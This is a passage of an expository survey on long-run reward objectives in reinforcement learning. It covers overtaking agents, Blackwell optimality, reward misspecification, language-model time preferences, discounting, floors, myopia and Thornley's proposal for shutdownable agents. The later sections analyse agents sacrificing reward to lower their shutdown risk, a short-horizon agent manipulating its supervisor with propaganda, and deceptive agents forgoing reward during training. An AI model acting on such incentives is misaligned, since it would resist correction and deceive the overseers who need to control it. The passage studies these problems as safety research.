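$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \beta \Big[\, r + \max_{a'} q(s',a') - \hat g - q(s,a) \Big].$$

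In this rule, $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\hat g$ is the program's current estimate of the gain, and $\beta$ is a small step size. Suppose the program's estimate for resting at a low stock is −8, and its other estimates are correct. It rests, receives 0 and reaches a medium stock, where its best action has a value of −5. Subtracting the estimated gain of 5 from the reward and adding the value of that action gives 0 − 5 − 5 = −10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from −8 to −10, which makes it −8.2.

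Once the estimates settle, resting at a low stock has a value of −10 and light fishing has a value of −14, so the program rests at once. Each period of delay would lose 4 units of reward. The limit average would permit any finite delay because this loss doesn't change it, but the learned values reflect the loss, so in this fishery the program acts like an overtaking agent.

### When the averages tie

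Relative values do not always protect the near term. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, presented at AISTATS in 2026, Boone and Tuynman (2025) object that the average is often "too asymptotic" as a measure of performance. They ask whether a program can learn policies that meet stricter standards, such as bias optimality and Blackwell optimality.

Their main example has two states and an unknown number $\theta$ close to 0. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 2 or move to the second state and earn 0. In the second, it can stay and earn $2+\theta$ or move to the first and earn 3. The agent should settle in the second state if $\theta$ is positive and in the first if $\theta$ is negative. If $\theta$ is exactly 0, staying in either state gives an average of 2, but an agent in the second state should still move to the first because it earns 3 by moving.

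The optimality equation may not capture that last point. When $\theta = 0$, the equation holds for any relative values in which the second state is worth between 1 and 2 more than the first. If a program converges to a difference of 1.5, it will stay in the second state forever and never collect the extra unit.

Noise adds another difficulty, because a program that estimates $\theta$ from noisy rewards will get a small positive or negative number even if the true value is 0. If it chooses by the sign, it will keep choosing wrongly about half the time, however much data it gathers. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, instead treats nearly equal policies as tied and then compares their biases. Its tolerance for ties after $t$ steps is $t^{-1/4}$, which shrinks more slowly than the sampling error. After 10,000 steps, the tolerance is 0.1 and the sampling error is on the order of 0.01.

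Boone and Tuynman prove two main results for finite, fully reachable MDPs:

- For every standard from average reward up to Blackwell optimality, the probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy approaches zero.
- A program can stop after finitely many steps, with any chosen level of confidence that it is right, only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equation. This condition is the same for every standard.

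In the two-state example with $\theta = 0$, HOPE eventually recommends the right policy, but we can never be confident that it has, because no amount of data rules out a tiny positive $\theta$.

These results also bear on how much a trained system would sacrifice. An ideal overtaking agent accepts any finite loss for a permanent gain of one billionth per period. A program that learns from noisy rewards must first detect that gain, which takes about $10^{18}$ observations if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. HOPE's tolerance doesn't fall below one billionth until step $10^{36}$. A system that can calculate the gain from a reliable model of its environment does not have this limitation.

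### A small error in the reward

Theoretical work on alignment also uses average reward, which can represent what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that maximizes the long-run average of a slightly wrong reward and thereby gets the worst possible average of the right one.

Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ in each period.
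- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, $M$. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1/1{,}000$. An agent that always moves on earns 99 per round, and a round takes 1,002 periods on average, so its long-run average is about 0.099, the highest possible. The lowest possible average is −1, which the agent gets if it reaches the instrumental goal and stays there forever.

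Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental goal a reward of 5, because reaching it is a good sign. Under the mistaken reward, an agent that stays there gets 5 per period, while one that keeps moving gets 105 per round, or about 0.105 per period. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1. Any mistaken reward above 0.1 has the same effect.

The mistake is damaging because it recurs in every period. If the designers had misstated the reward in only finitely many periods, a limit-average agent would have ignored the error. Patience makes the problem worse. With the same mistaken reward of 5, a discounting agent stays at the instrumental goal only if its discount factor is above about 0.951. With a discount factor of 0.9, it still moves on to collect the 100, as the designers intended.

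Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning a reward from human choices can produce this error. A standard method assumes that people judge two short stretches of behavior only by the rewards within them. People may also consider what will follow. For example, someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may choose them over ice cream because they expect better health. The method can then mistake a state's relative value for its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the learned reward equals the relative value plus a constant. In the three-state example with $\epsilon$ set to 1/1,000, an agent trained on that reward gets an average of −1 for any $M$ above about 1.001.

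The general theorem about slight errors covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the error to be too restrictive for real settings. They think the problem is likely wherever the agent can visit highly rewarding states only rarely but can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. The example shows what would happen if a system pursued a long-run average and its reward were slightly wrong, and it does not depend on whether existing systems pursue one.

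### Time preferences of language models

Researchers have also asked language models to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The most systematic of these studies, *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The study repeated every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and calculated the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices.

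The rates ranged from 3.8 to 11.4 percent. The last column of the table shows the longest standard sacrifice an agent would accept if it discounted reward at that rate and the later gain equaled the loss.

| Model | Implied annual rate | Longest loss accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | about 18 years |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | about 14 years |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | about 13 years |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | about 6 years |
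| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | about 6 years |

Newer models tended to choose more consistently. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names, the implied rates hardly changed. Differences between models accounted for about 98 percent of the variation.

An overtaking agent that treated each dollar as a unit of reward would take every later sum on offer, even $100.10 in a month over $100 now. None of the models' fitted rates matches that pattern. But dollars are not units of reward, and the user can invest them. If a savings account pays 4 percent, an adviser who cares equally about the user's welfare at all times should still prefer $100 now to $103 in a year. A rate of 4 or 5 percent may therefore reflect ordinary financial advice rather than how the model weighs the future.

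Other studies found less consistent choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and assumed that a reward $D$ days away is worth $1/(1+kD)$ of its immediate value. The models' $k$ was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people.

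Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. In some versions, the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the six-month option met the deadline. The small open model Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including o3, GPT-5.4 and models in the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

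In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the tested models did not show the expected pattern of becoming more willing to wait as the extra payment grew or the delay shrank.

Instructions can change a model's apparent patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to choose between small sums at different dates, after telling them to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted their choices strongly in the requested direction. Most of the others shifted little, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used no instructions, but made the odds of a long-term answer from Qwen3-4B about 3.4 times higher by adding a vector to its internal activations.

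#### What these choices reveal

A choice that one sentence can reverse is weak evidence that a model has a fixed objective. But a model with long-term aims of its own could still answer a question about money as instructed, so the reversal is not evidence against a fixed objective either. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the interest rates they measured carry over to other settings.

The delays in these tests are also too short to distinguish a patient agent from an infinitely patient one. If an agent discounts at 0.01 percent a year, a reward ten years away keeps 99.9 percent of its value, so the agent's choices would look almost the same as those of an agent that does not discount at all.

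Better evidence would come from situations where a system can bring about a long-term effect only by giving something up. For example, researchers could test whether it sacrifices success on its current task to cause something that happens after the task ends. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), deployed language-model agents still work within a single episode and then stop, and the user decides when they start again. They therefore have few opportunities to reveal such an aim in ordinary use.

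The term "time horizon" can cause confusion here because, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains, it often refers to the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. This is a measure of ability, not of how far into the future the agent cares about. An agent that can complete a month-long project may care about nothing beyond the project, and one that fails after an hour could in principle care about the next thousand years.

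### Why training does not settle the objective

Most reinforcement learning uses discounted reward and finite episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at a task. A system trained this way need not be impatient or care only about the current episode, because training scores behavior, and different objectives can produce the same behavior.

In the fishery without a collapse, the best policy for every discount factor above about 0.71 is to fish lightly at a high stock and otherwise rest. This policy is therefore Blackwell optimal, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that every Blackwell optimal policy also gives the best long-run average. If engineers train a fleet with a discount factor of 0.8 and it learns this policy perfectly, its behavior is consistent with an objective that has a discount factor of 0.8, a discount factor of 0.999 or no discounting.

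The difference could appear in a new environment. Suppose a low fish stock recovers only after 100 consecutive periods without fishing, while light fishing at the low stock still earns 1 per period. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 keeps fishing, because resting the stock is worthwhile only at discount factors above about 0.984. An agent that maximizes the long-run average eventually rests the stock.

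Training in separate episodes also leaves open whether a system cares about what happens after an episode ends. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot one day at a time and reset the warehouse every night. A robot that cares only about today's deliveries and one that cares about all future deliveries will behave the same way, because nothing either one does today can affect tomorrow. If the engineers later stop resetting the warehouse, the second robot might spend a week rearranging the shelves to save a minute on every later day, but the first would not.

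The discount factor used in training may not express what the designers want. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare waiting decisions across biology, economics and machine learning, and note that reinforcement learning mostly treats the discount factor as a setting chosen for computational convenience.

A program trained to maximize average reward may learn habits that raise the average in its training environment without acquiring any objective about the infinite future. What the system comes to pursue may depend less on the formal training criterion than on other features of training, such as which situations it includes and which behaviors are easiest to learn.

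### What if the future ends?

No machine runs forever, which suggests that an objective defined over an endless future can't describe one. A constant probability $p$ of ending after each period acts as a discount factor of $1-p$. When $p$ is small, the longest standard sacrifice an overtaking agent accepts is therefore about

$$N \approx \frac{1}{p}\,\ln(1+e/L).$$

The expected lifetime is $1/p$ periods. If the later gain equals the loss, the agent accepts a loss lasting at most about 69 percent of that lifetime. If the gain is a hundredth of the loss, the limit is about 1 percent. When the chance of ending in each period is one in a million, these limits are about 693,000 and 10,000 periods.

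Only the overtaking agent loses its extreme patience this way. If the future is certain to end, every policy has a long-run average of 0, so a limit-average agent is indifferent between all of them. If the agent believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that the future is endless, and can't affect that chance, it chooses its policy entirely for that case, even though it believes the future will almost certainly end.

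When the reward stream ends also depends on the reward. Switching off a robot ends the stream if the robot receives reward only while it runs. But if its reward depends on how many trees exist in the world, the stream continues after the robot is gone, so the chance that people will replace it next year does not reduce the weight it gives to the next century's trees.

#### When the agent can make the end less likely

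The formula assumes that the agent cannot influence $p$. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a fixed discount factor may be inaccurate if termination depends on the agent's actions. The table shows what a lower risk is worth to an agent that earns 1 per period.

| Chance of ending per period | Expected total reward | Longest loss accepted, $e = L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 68 periods |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 138 periods |
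| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 692 periods |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 69,314 periods |

Cutting the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 doubles the agent's expected total from 100 to 200. The next halving adds 200, and the one after that adds 400. If every halving requires the same sacrifice, each is more worthwhile than the last. An agent that starts out with limited patience therefore has a reason to reduce the risk, and it becomes willing to make longer sacrifices as the risk falls. Saklakov's model of an agent that makes sacrifices to eliminate the risk of shutdown is the extreme case.

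Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for a single decision gives a similar result. They advise waiting as long as the reward's percentage growth rate is higher than the discount rate. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year, and the hazard of losing it is 5 percent a year, the best time to collect it is after 20 years, or after 100 years if the agent can lower the hazard to 1 percent.

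The limit on sacrifice can disappear even if the end is certain. Suppose that, once period $t$ is reached, the chance of ending right after it is $1/(t+1)$. The probability of reaching period $t$ is then $1/t$, which approaches zero. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without bound, so a fixed gain in every period until the end, however small, has an infinite expected total. An overtaking agent would accept any finite loss to get it.

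Uncertainty about a constant risk can have the same effect. If the agent considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability of reaching period $t$ is again $1/t$. The small chance that $p$ is extremely low adds enough expected reward to remove the limit. Tannira and Bettencourt show more generally that averaging over uncertain hazards produces a discount rate that falls with the delay $D$. One special case is the curve $1/(1+kD)$, which psychologists fit to human choices and Rios-Sialer and colleagues used for language models. The weights on that curve also have an infinite sum, so anyone who followed it literally when choosing a plan for all time would accept a standard sacrifice of any length, even with the $k$ of 0.013 measured in people.

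An end to the future therefore limits how much an overtaking agent will sacrifice only if the agent's expected remaining lifetime stays below some fixed bound whichever plan it follows.

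## Objectives that give the near term weight

Designers who cannot rely on a limited future to restrain an agent can change its objective. A useful test is whether the new objective limits the standard sacrifice, in which the agent loses $L$ per period for $N$ periods and then gains $e$ per period forever.

### Breaking ties

The smallest change is to keep the limit average and break ties by bias. Suppose an agent can gain 1 per period forever after losing 1 per period for either one period or 1,000 periods. Both plans have the same long-run average, so a limit-average agent may choose the longer loss. The plan with the longer loss has a bias 1,998 lower, so an agent that breaks ties by bias chooses the shorter one.

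If the loss of 1,000 periods is the only way to get the gain, the tie-breaking agent accepts it, and would accept the loss of a million periods too. Tie-breaking prevents pointless losses but does not limit losses that bring a lasting gain. Tie-breaking also gives the agent a reason to avoid pauses.

Blackwell optimality has the same strength and weakness. It also spares designers from choosing among a class of long-run valuations because, as Flesch and colleagues explain, a single Blackwell-optimal policy is best under all of them.

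This repair can fail if the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example of such a problem that has no Blackwell optimal policy. When the uncertainty about each action in each state is separate, some policy always comes as close as one likes to the best discounted value per period, for all discount factors close enough to 1. They prove that the policies with this property are exactly the average-optimal ones, so accepting a close approximation brings back the indifference to finite losses. Blackwell optimal policies do exist, however, for the most common models of separate uncertainty.

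### Discounting

Discounting limits the sacrifice an agent will accept, but it does so for useful projects as well as harmful ones. If each period is a day, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would refuse to give up a ton of steel a day for 70 days to rebuild a furnace, even if the mill then produced an extra ton a day forever.

Thornley describes a trade-off between patience and the ability to shut an agent down. A less patient agent will sacrifice less to control its shutdown button, but it is also less useful because it will pass up some worthwhile investments.

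Discounting also neglects the far future. Chichilnisky describes an economy that needs trees and must invest in them early on, or they will eventually die out. Suppose the investment lowers reward by 0.01 per period for 100 periods. Without it, the trees are gone after period 500 and reward falls from 0.5 to 0 forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, skipping the investment gains 0.63 in discounted reward and loses only 0.33, so the agent lets the trees die. A higher discount factor would save them here, but for every discount factor, the trees die if the delay is long enough.

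### Adding a term for the long run

Chichilnisky's remedy is to count both discounted reward and the long run. In one version, the value of a stream $u$ is

$$W(u) = (1-w)\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}u_t \;+\; w\,g(u),$$

where $g(u)$ is the long-run average and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ normalizes the discounted sum so that a constant stream of 1 is worth 1. In the tree example, giving the long run a weight of just 1 percent is enough to make the agent invest.

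This formula belongs to a larger family. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, looks for rankings that compare every pair of streams, respond to every generation's utility, and are a dictatorship of neither the present nor the future. She adds two technical conditions. The ranking must be continuous, and the rate at which it trades one generation's utility for another's must not depend on how well off they are. Her theorem says that every such ranking has the form

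$$W(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\lambda_t u_t + \varphi(u).$$

The weights $\lambda_t$ are positive and have a finite sum, but they need not shrink at a constant rate. The term $\varphi$ is additive and not always zero, but it is zero for any stream that is zero from some period on. One possible $\varphi$ is the long-run average, suitably extended to streams whose running averages do not converge.

#### What the mixture accepts

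The first formula gives an exact condition for accepting the standard sacrifice:

1. The sacrifice changes the normalized discounted sum by $\gamma^N(L+e) - L$.
2. It raises the long-run average by $e$.
3. The agent therefore accepts if $(1-w)\left[\gamma^N(L+e) - L\right] + we > 0$.
4. The term $\gamma^N(L+e)$ is positive for every finite $N$. If $we \ge (1-w)L$, the agent accepts a loss of any finite length.
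5. If $we < (1-w)L$, the agent accepts only if

$$N < \frac{1}{-\ln\gamma}\,\ln\frac{(1-w)(L+e)}{(1-w)L - we}.$$

The table shows the longest loss the agent accepts with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$.

| Weight on the long run, $w$ | $e = 1$ | $e = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 periods | none |
| 0.25 | 109 periods | 1 period |
| 0.5 | no limit | 1 period |
| 0.99 | no limit | 459 periods |
| 0.995 | no limit | no limit |

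The mixture limits how much an agent will give up per period over a very long stretch, but not how long that stretch can be. With $w = 0.1$, an agent would give up as much as 0.11 per period for a billion periods to gain 1 per period afterward, but it would not give up 0.2 per period for that long.

Every member of Chichilnisky's family has this problem. The weights $\lambda_t$ have a finite sum, so a loss of $L$ per period lowers the total value by at most $L$ times that sum, however long it lasts. The later gain adds a fixed positive amount through $\varphi$. If $L$ is small enough compared with $e$, the gain outweighs the loss for every $N$. Her theorem therefore implies that, under every ranking that meets her conditions, some sacrifices are worth making no matter how many periods they last before the gain.

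#### Why the agent may never start

The mixture has a second problem when the agent can choose when to begin the sacrifice. With $w = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = e = 1$ and a loss lasting 1,000 periods, the sacrifice is worth 0.00004 more than the constant stream if it starts at once, 0.32 more if it starts after 100 periods, and almost 0.5 more if it starts after 1,000. Waiting moves the loss into periods with less weight and leaves the long-run gain unchanged, so no starting date is best, and an agent that reconsiders in every period can postpone forever.

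The limits in the table also apply only to a sacrifice that starts now. An agent with $w = 0.25$ refuses to begin a loss of 1,000 periods today. It would approve a plan to begin the same loss 110 periods from now, but would refuse when the date arrived. Its choice changes because the discounted weights restart from each new present, while the weight on the long run stays the same.

Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, prove that both problems arise in a standard growth model. One can improve any plan by following the discounted plan for longer before turning to the long run, so no plan is optimal. They therefore treat the generations as players in a game. Each generation has the mixed objective, controls the economy's stock only briefly, and takes the behavior of later generations as given.

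The result depends on the size of the initial capital stock. If it is small and additional capital is very productive, the economy saves exactly as much as it would under discounting alone. One generation's extra saving would not change where the stock eventually settles, so the long-run term does not affect that generation's choice.

The long-run term can protect a large stock, such as a rich fishery or forest. Each generation may expect that if it takes the stock below some threshold, later generations will run it down to the level that is optimal under discounting. Using up a little now would then do permanent damage.

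Suppose a stock of size $k$ grows by $2\sqrt{k}$ per year, the discount rate is 5 percent and the weight on the long run is $w = 0.5$. Discounting alone leads to a stock of 400, where one more unit returns 5 percent a year. In their 2014 draft, Asheim and Ekeland find that generations who coordinate on nearly the best equilibrium conserve any stock up to the point where the return equals $1-w$ times the discount rate. Here that is a stock of 1,600, which lets people consume 80 a year instead of 40. But a stock of 300 still grows only to 400, even if $w$ is close to 1.

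This is close to the pattern Asheim and Ekeland prefer, in which people conserve for poorer descendants but have no unlimited duty to save for richer ones. However, saving is limited because each generation cannot control the next, not because of the mixed objective itself. An agent that could bind itself to a plan might therefore behave quite differently.

A discount rate that falls over time can restore a best plan. Chichilnisky reports that in a model of a renewable resource, a best plan exists only if the discount rate approaches zero. She also cites tentative evidence that people discount in a similar way, at about 15 percent a year for delays of up to five years and 2 percent a year for delays of a hundred years.

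This helps in the standard sacrifice because, if the weight of period $t$ is proportional to $1/t^2$, neighboring periods in the distant future have nearly equal weights, so postponing the loss eventually gives up more value than it saves. With $L = e = 1$ and a loss lasting 1,000 periods, the best time to begin is after about 2,400 periods. But if the agent restarts its count of $t$ at every period, it will postpone again when that time comes.

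### Floors

Designers can also forbid plans regardless of their later rewards, for example by requiring that the reward never fall below a floor in any period. If the constant stream gives a reward of 10 per period and the floor is 8, the agent can't accept a loss of 5 for even one period, however large the permanent gain that follows. It can still accept a loss of 1 per period for any length of time.

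A floor can easily forbid too much. In the workshop, a floor of 1 forbids overhauling the worn machine because the overhaul earns nothing for one period, even though the owner would break even after two periods.

A more flexible rule applies the floor to averages over short stretches. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as required, call such rules window mean-payoff objectives. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, defines the fixed-window version, which requires that, after some finite initial stretch, the average reward counted from each period reach a threshold within $\ell$ periods.

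Requiring a good average within a fixed window is stricter than requiring a good long-run average. Suppose a system earns 0 for one period and 1 for one, then 0 for two and 1 for four, then 0 for three and 1 for nine, and so on. Its long-run average is 1, but the stretches of 0s grow without limit, so no fixed window is long enough to guarantee an average of even 1/2. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, a 2013 paper on window objectives, also gives a case that satisfies the long-run requirement but none of the window requirements.

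The ordinary window objective exempts an initial stretch, which allows a standard sacrifice of any finite length, so the objective has finite-stretch indifference. The "direct" version removes the exemption and applies from the first period.

If the threshold equals the reward of the constant stream, the direct version allows a standard sacrifice exactly when

$$N\left(1+\frac{L}{e}\right) \le \ell .$$

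The left side is the break-even time, so the agent must recover its losses within one window. With a window of 100 periods, it can lose 1 per period for at most 50 periods to gain 1 per period afterward. If the later gain is 0.01 per period, it cannot accept even one period of that loss. A window of two periods allows the workshop's overhaul.

A window limits how long a loss can last, but it can still allow a very large one. Suppose rewards must average at least 8 over every window of 100 periods, and a plan yields a reward of 11 per period after a single bad one. The reward in the bad period can be as low as −289. If that number represents deaths, designers may also want to set a minimum reward for each period.

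#### Finding a policy that respects the floor

Window objectives can be easier to compute with than long-run averages. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) describes them as conservative approximations of the classical objectives. In games between two opponents, the fixed-window version can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model and the window, whereas nobody has found a polynomial-time method for long-run averages.

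Gaba combines two thresholds in one policy. The lower one must hold however unlucky the agent is, and the higher one must hold with probability 1. For example, a delivery service might guarantee a basic level of service even if every road that could close does, and a better level under ordinary conditions. With a fixed window, this problem is still solvable in polynomial time. The policy may need more memory, because it has to track how much of each window remains. These results use the version that exempts an initial stretch, so they don't guarantee good service from the first day.

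#### Choosing the floor

Deciding what to measure is harder than solving the mathematical problem. A floor on a mill's steel output does not protect people who drink from the river beside it. To protect them, designers would need a floor on water quality, and perhaps others for noise, wages and accidents. An agent could still cause any harm the list leaves out.

Floors are also harder to set when outcomes are uncertain. A floor of 8 on expected reward permits an even gamble between 20 and −4, but a floor that must hold with certainty forbids any action with even a slight chance of falling below it, which might leave the agent with no permitted action. Two thresholds like Gaba's are a compromise, though designers still have to choose both.

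If a drought puts every option below the floor, the agent needs a second rule, such as minimizing the shortfall. If conditions improve until people live at a level of 100, a floor of 8 still lets the agent reduce them to 8 for any length of time. Raising the floor as conditions improve would prevent that, but it would also rule out more of the temporary losses that people might willingly accept.

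### Short horizons and human approval

An agent that counts only the present period refuses every standard sacrifice and also refuses to overhaul the machine. People can make such an agent useful by judging the later effects of its actions for it. Its reward in each period is then the immediate result plus a score for how promising a person thinks the action is. Training optimizes each action for that period's reward and ignores what happens afterward.

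If an action loses 1 now but the person's approval score for it is 1.5 higher than for the alternative, the agent takes it. The agent will continue a loss for 1,000 periods only if it gets enough approval in each period, so the person can end the loss at any time by withholding approval. The agent has no reason to accept a loss now to win approval later.

When an agent seeks immediate approval, the quality of the supervisor's judgment is crucial. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online post about short-horizon agents, notes that such an agent has a reason to manipulate its supervisor. It describes an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the novel may be persuaded to approve, while one who doesn't read it cannot judge its effects well. If supervisors reject whatever they cannot judge, the agent can take only actions with obvious and immediate benefits.

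Training an agent on immediate rewards also doesn't guarantee that it will care only about them. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that maximizes the present episode's reward should press it. Refusing resembles a deceptive agent's choice to give up reward during training to gain something later.

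Even an agent with a short horizon might refuse, for several reasons:

- It may not know when it is acting. If pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10 percent chance of being past that step does better not to press.
- It may expect its predecessors to reason as it does. If every agent presses, each ends up with −9, and if none does, each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's therefore refuses.
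- It may have a different short-term goal, such as leaving the button alone.

The second case depends on the agent making decisions in an unusual way. An agent that considers only what its action causes would press the button, because it cannot change what its predecessor did. The post suggests designing agents to reason in this narrower way, but notes that such an agent might replace itself with one that doesn't.

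### No preference about the length of its life

Designers could try to make an agent neutral about when people shut it down, rather than limit how far ahead it looks. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. An agent with POST may prefer one life of 100 periods to another, but it has no preference between a life of 100 periods and one of 101.

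Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A lack of preference in this sense is less sensitive to changes in reward than indifference is. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, adding a single unit of reward to the long one makes the agent prefer it. An agent with POST still chooses at random, no matter how much reward is added.

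Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions imply a property called Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximizes expected utility as if it were certain that it could not affect the chance of shutdown at any moment, so it will not give up anything to make shutdown less likely.

An ordinary maximizer of total reward that earns 1 per period would give up as much as 100 in reward to cut its chance of shutdown in each period from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, while an agent with Neutrality+ would give up nothing.

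The same agent could still accept a long standard sacrifice, because a chance of shutdown that it treats as fixed limits its patience only in the way a discount factor would. POST is meant to ensure that people can stop the agent's projects, but it does not make those projects harmless.

Thornley argues that this works even if the agent wants only to make paperclips. It would still try to make as many as possible in a life of any given length, but it would not give up paperclips to live longer. An agent that worked to increase its user's bank balance instead could be useful for the same reason.

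#### Training and keeping the property

Thornley expects POST to be easier to instill than a general aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human judgments. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown is resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work is not. Choosing at random between lives of different lengths is a much simpler pattern to train.

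Ordinary training does not produce this pattern, because every MDP has an optimal policy that never randomizes. Thornley's method gives the agent less reward if it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then cannot alternate between lengths, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues found that the method worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents. Those tests do not show that it would work in a system that understands shutdown and has many ways to prevent it.

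One worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences might make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose it prefers a long life with 10 paperclips to an equally long one with 9, but has no preference between either and some short life. It might trade the long life with 10 paperclips for the short life, then trade the short life for the long life with 9. To avoid such losses, it might fill the gaps in its preferences and begin to care about when it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid these trades without changing its preferences by making a plan and sticking to it.

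POST doesn't specify how an agent should compare two endless lives. If endless lives count as having the same length, the agent could rank them by long-run average or by overtaking. It would then still accept a standard sacrifice of any length when choosing between two endless lives.
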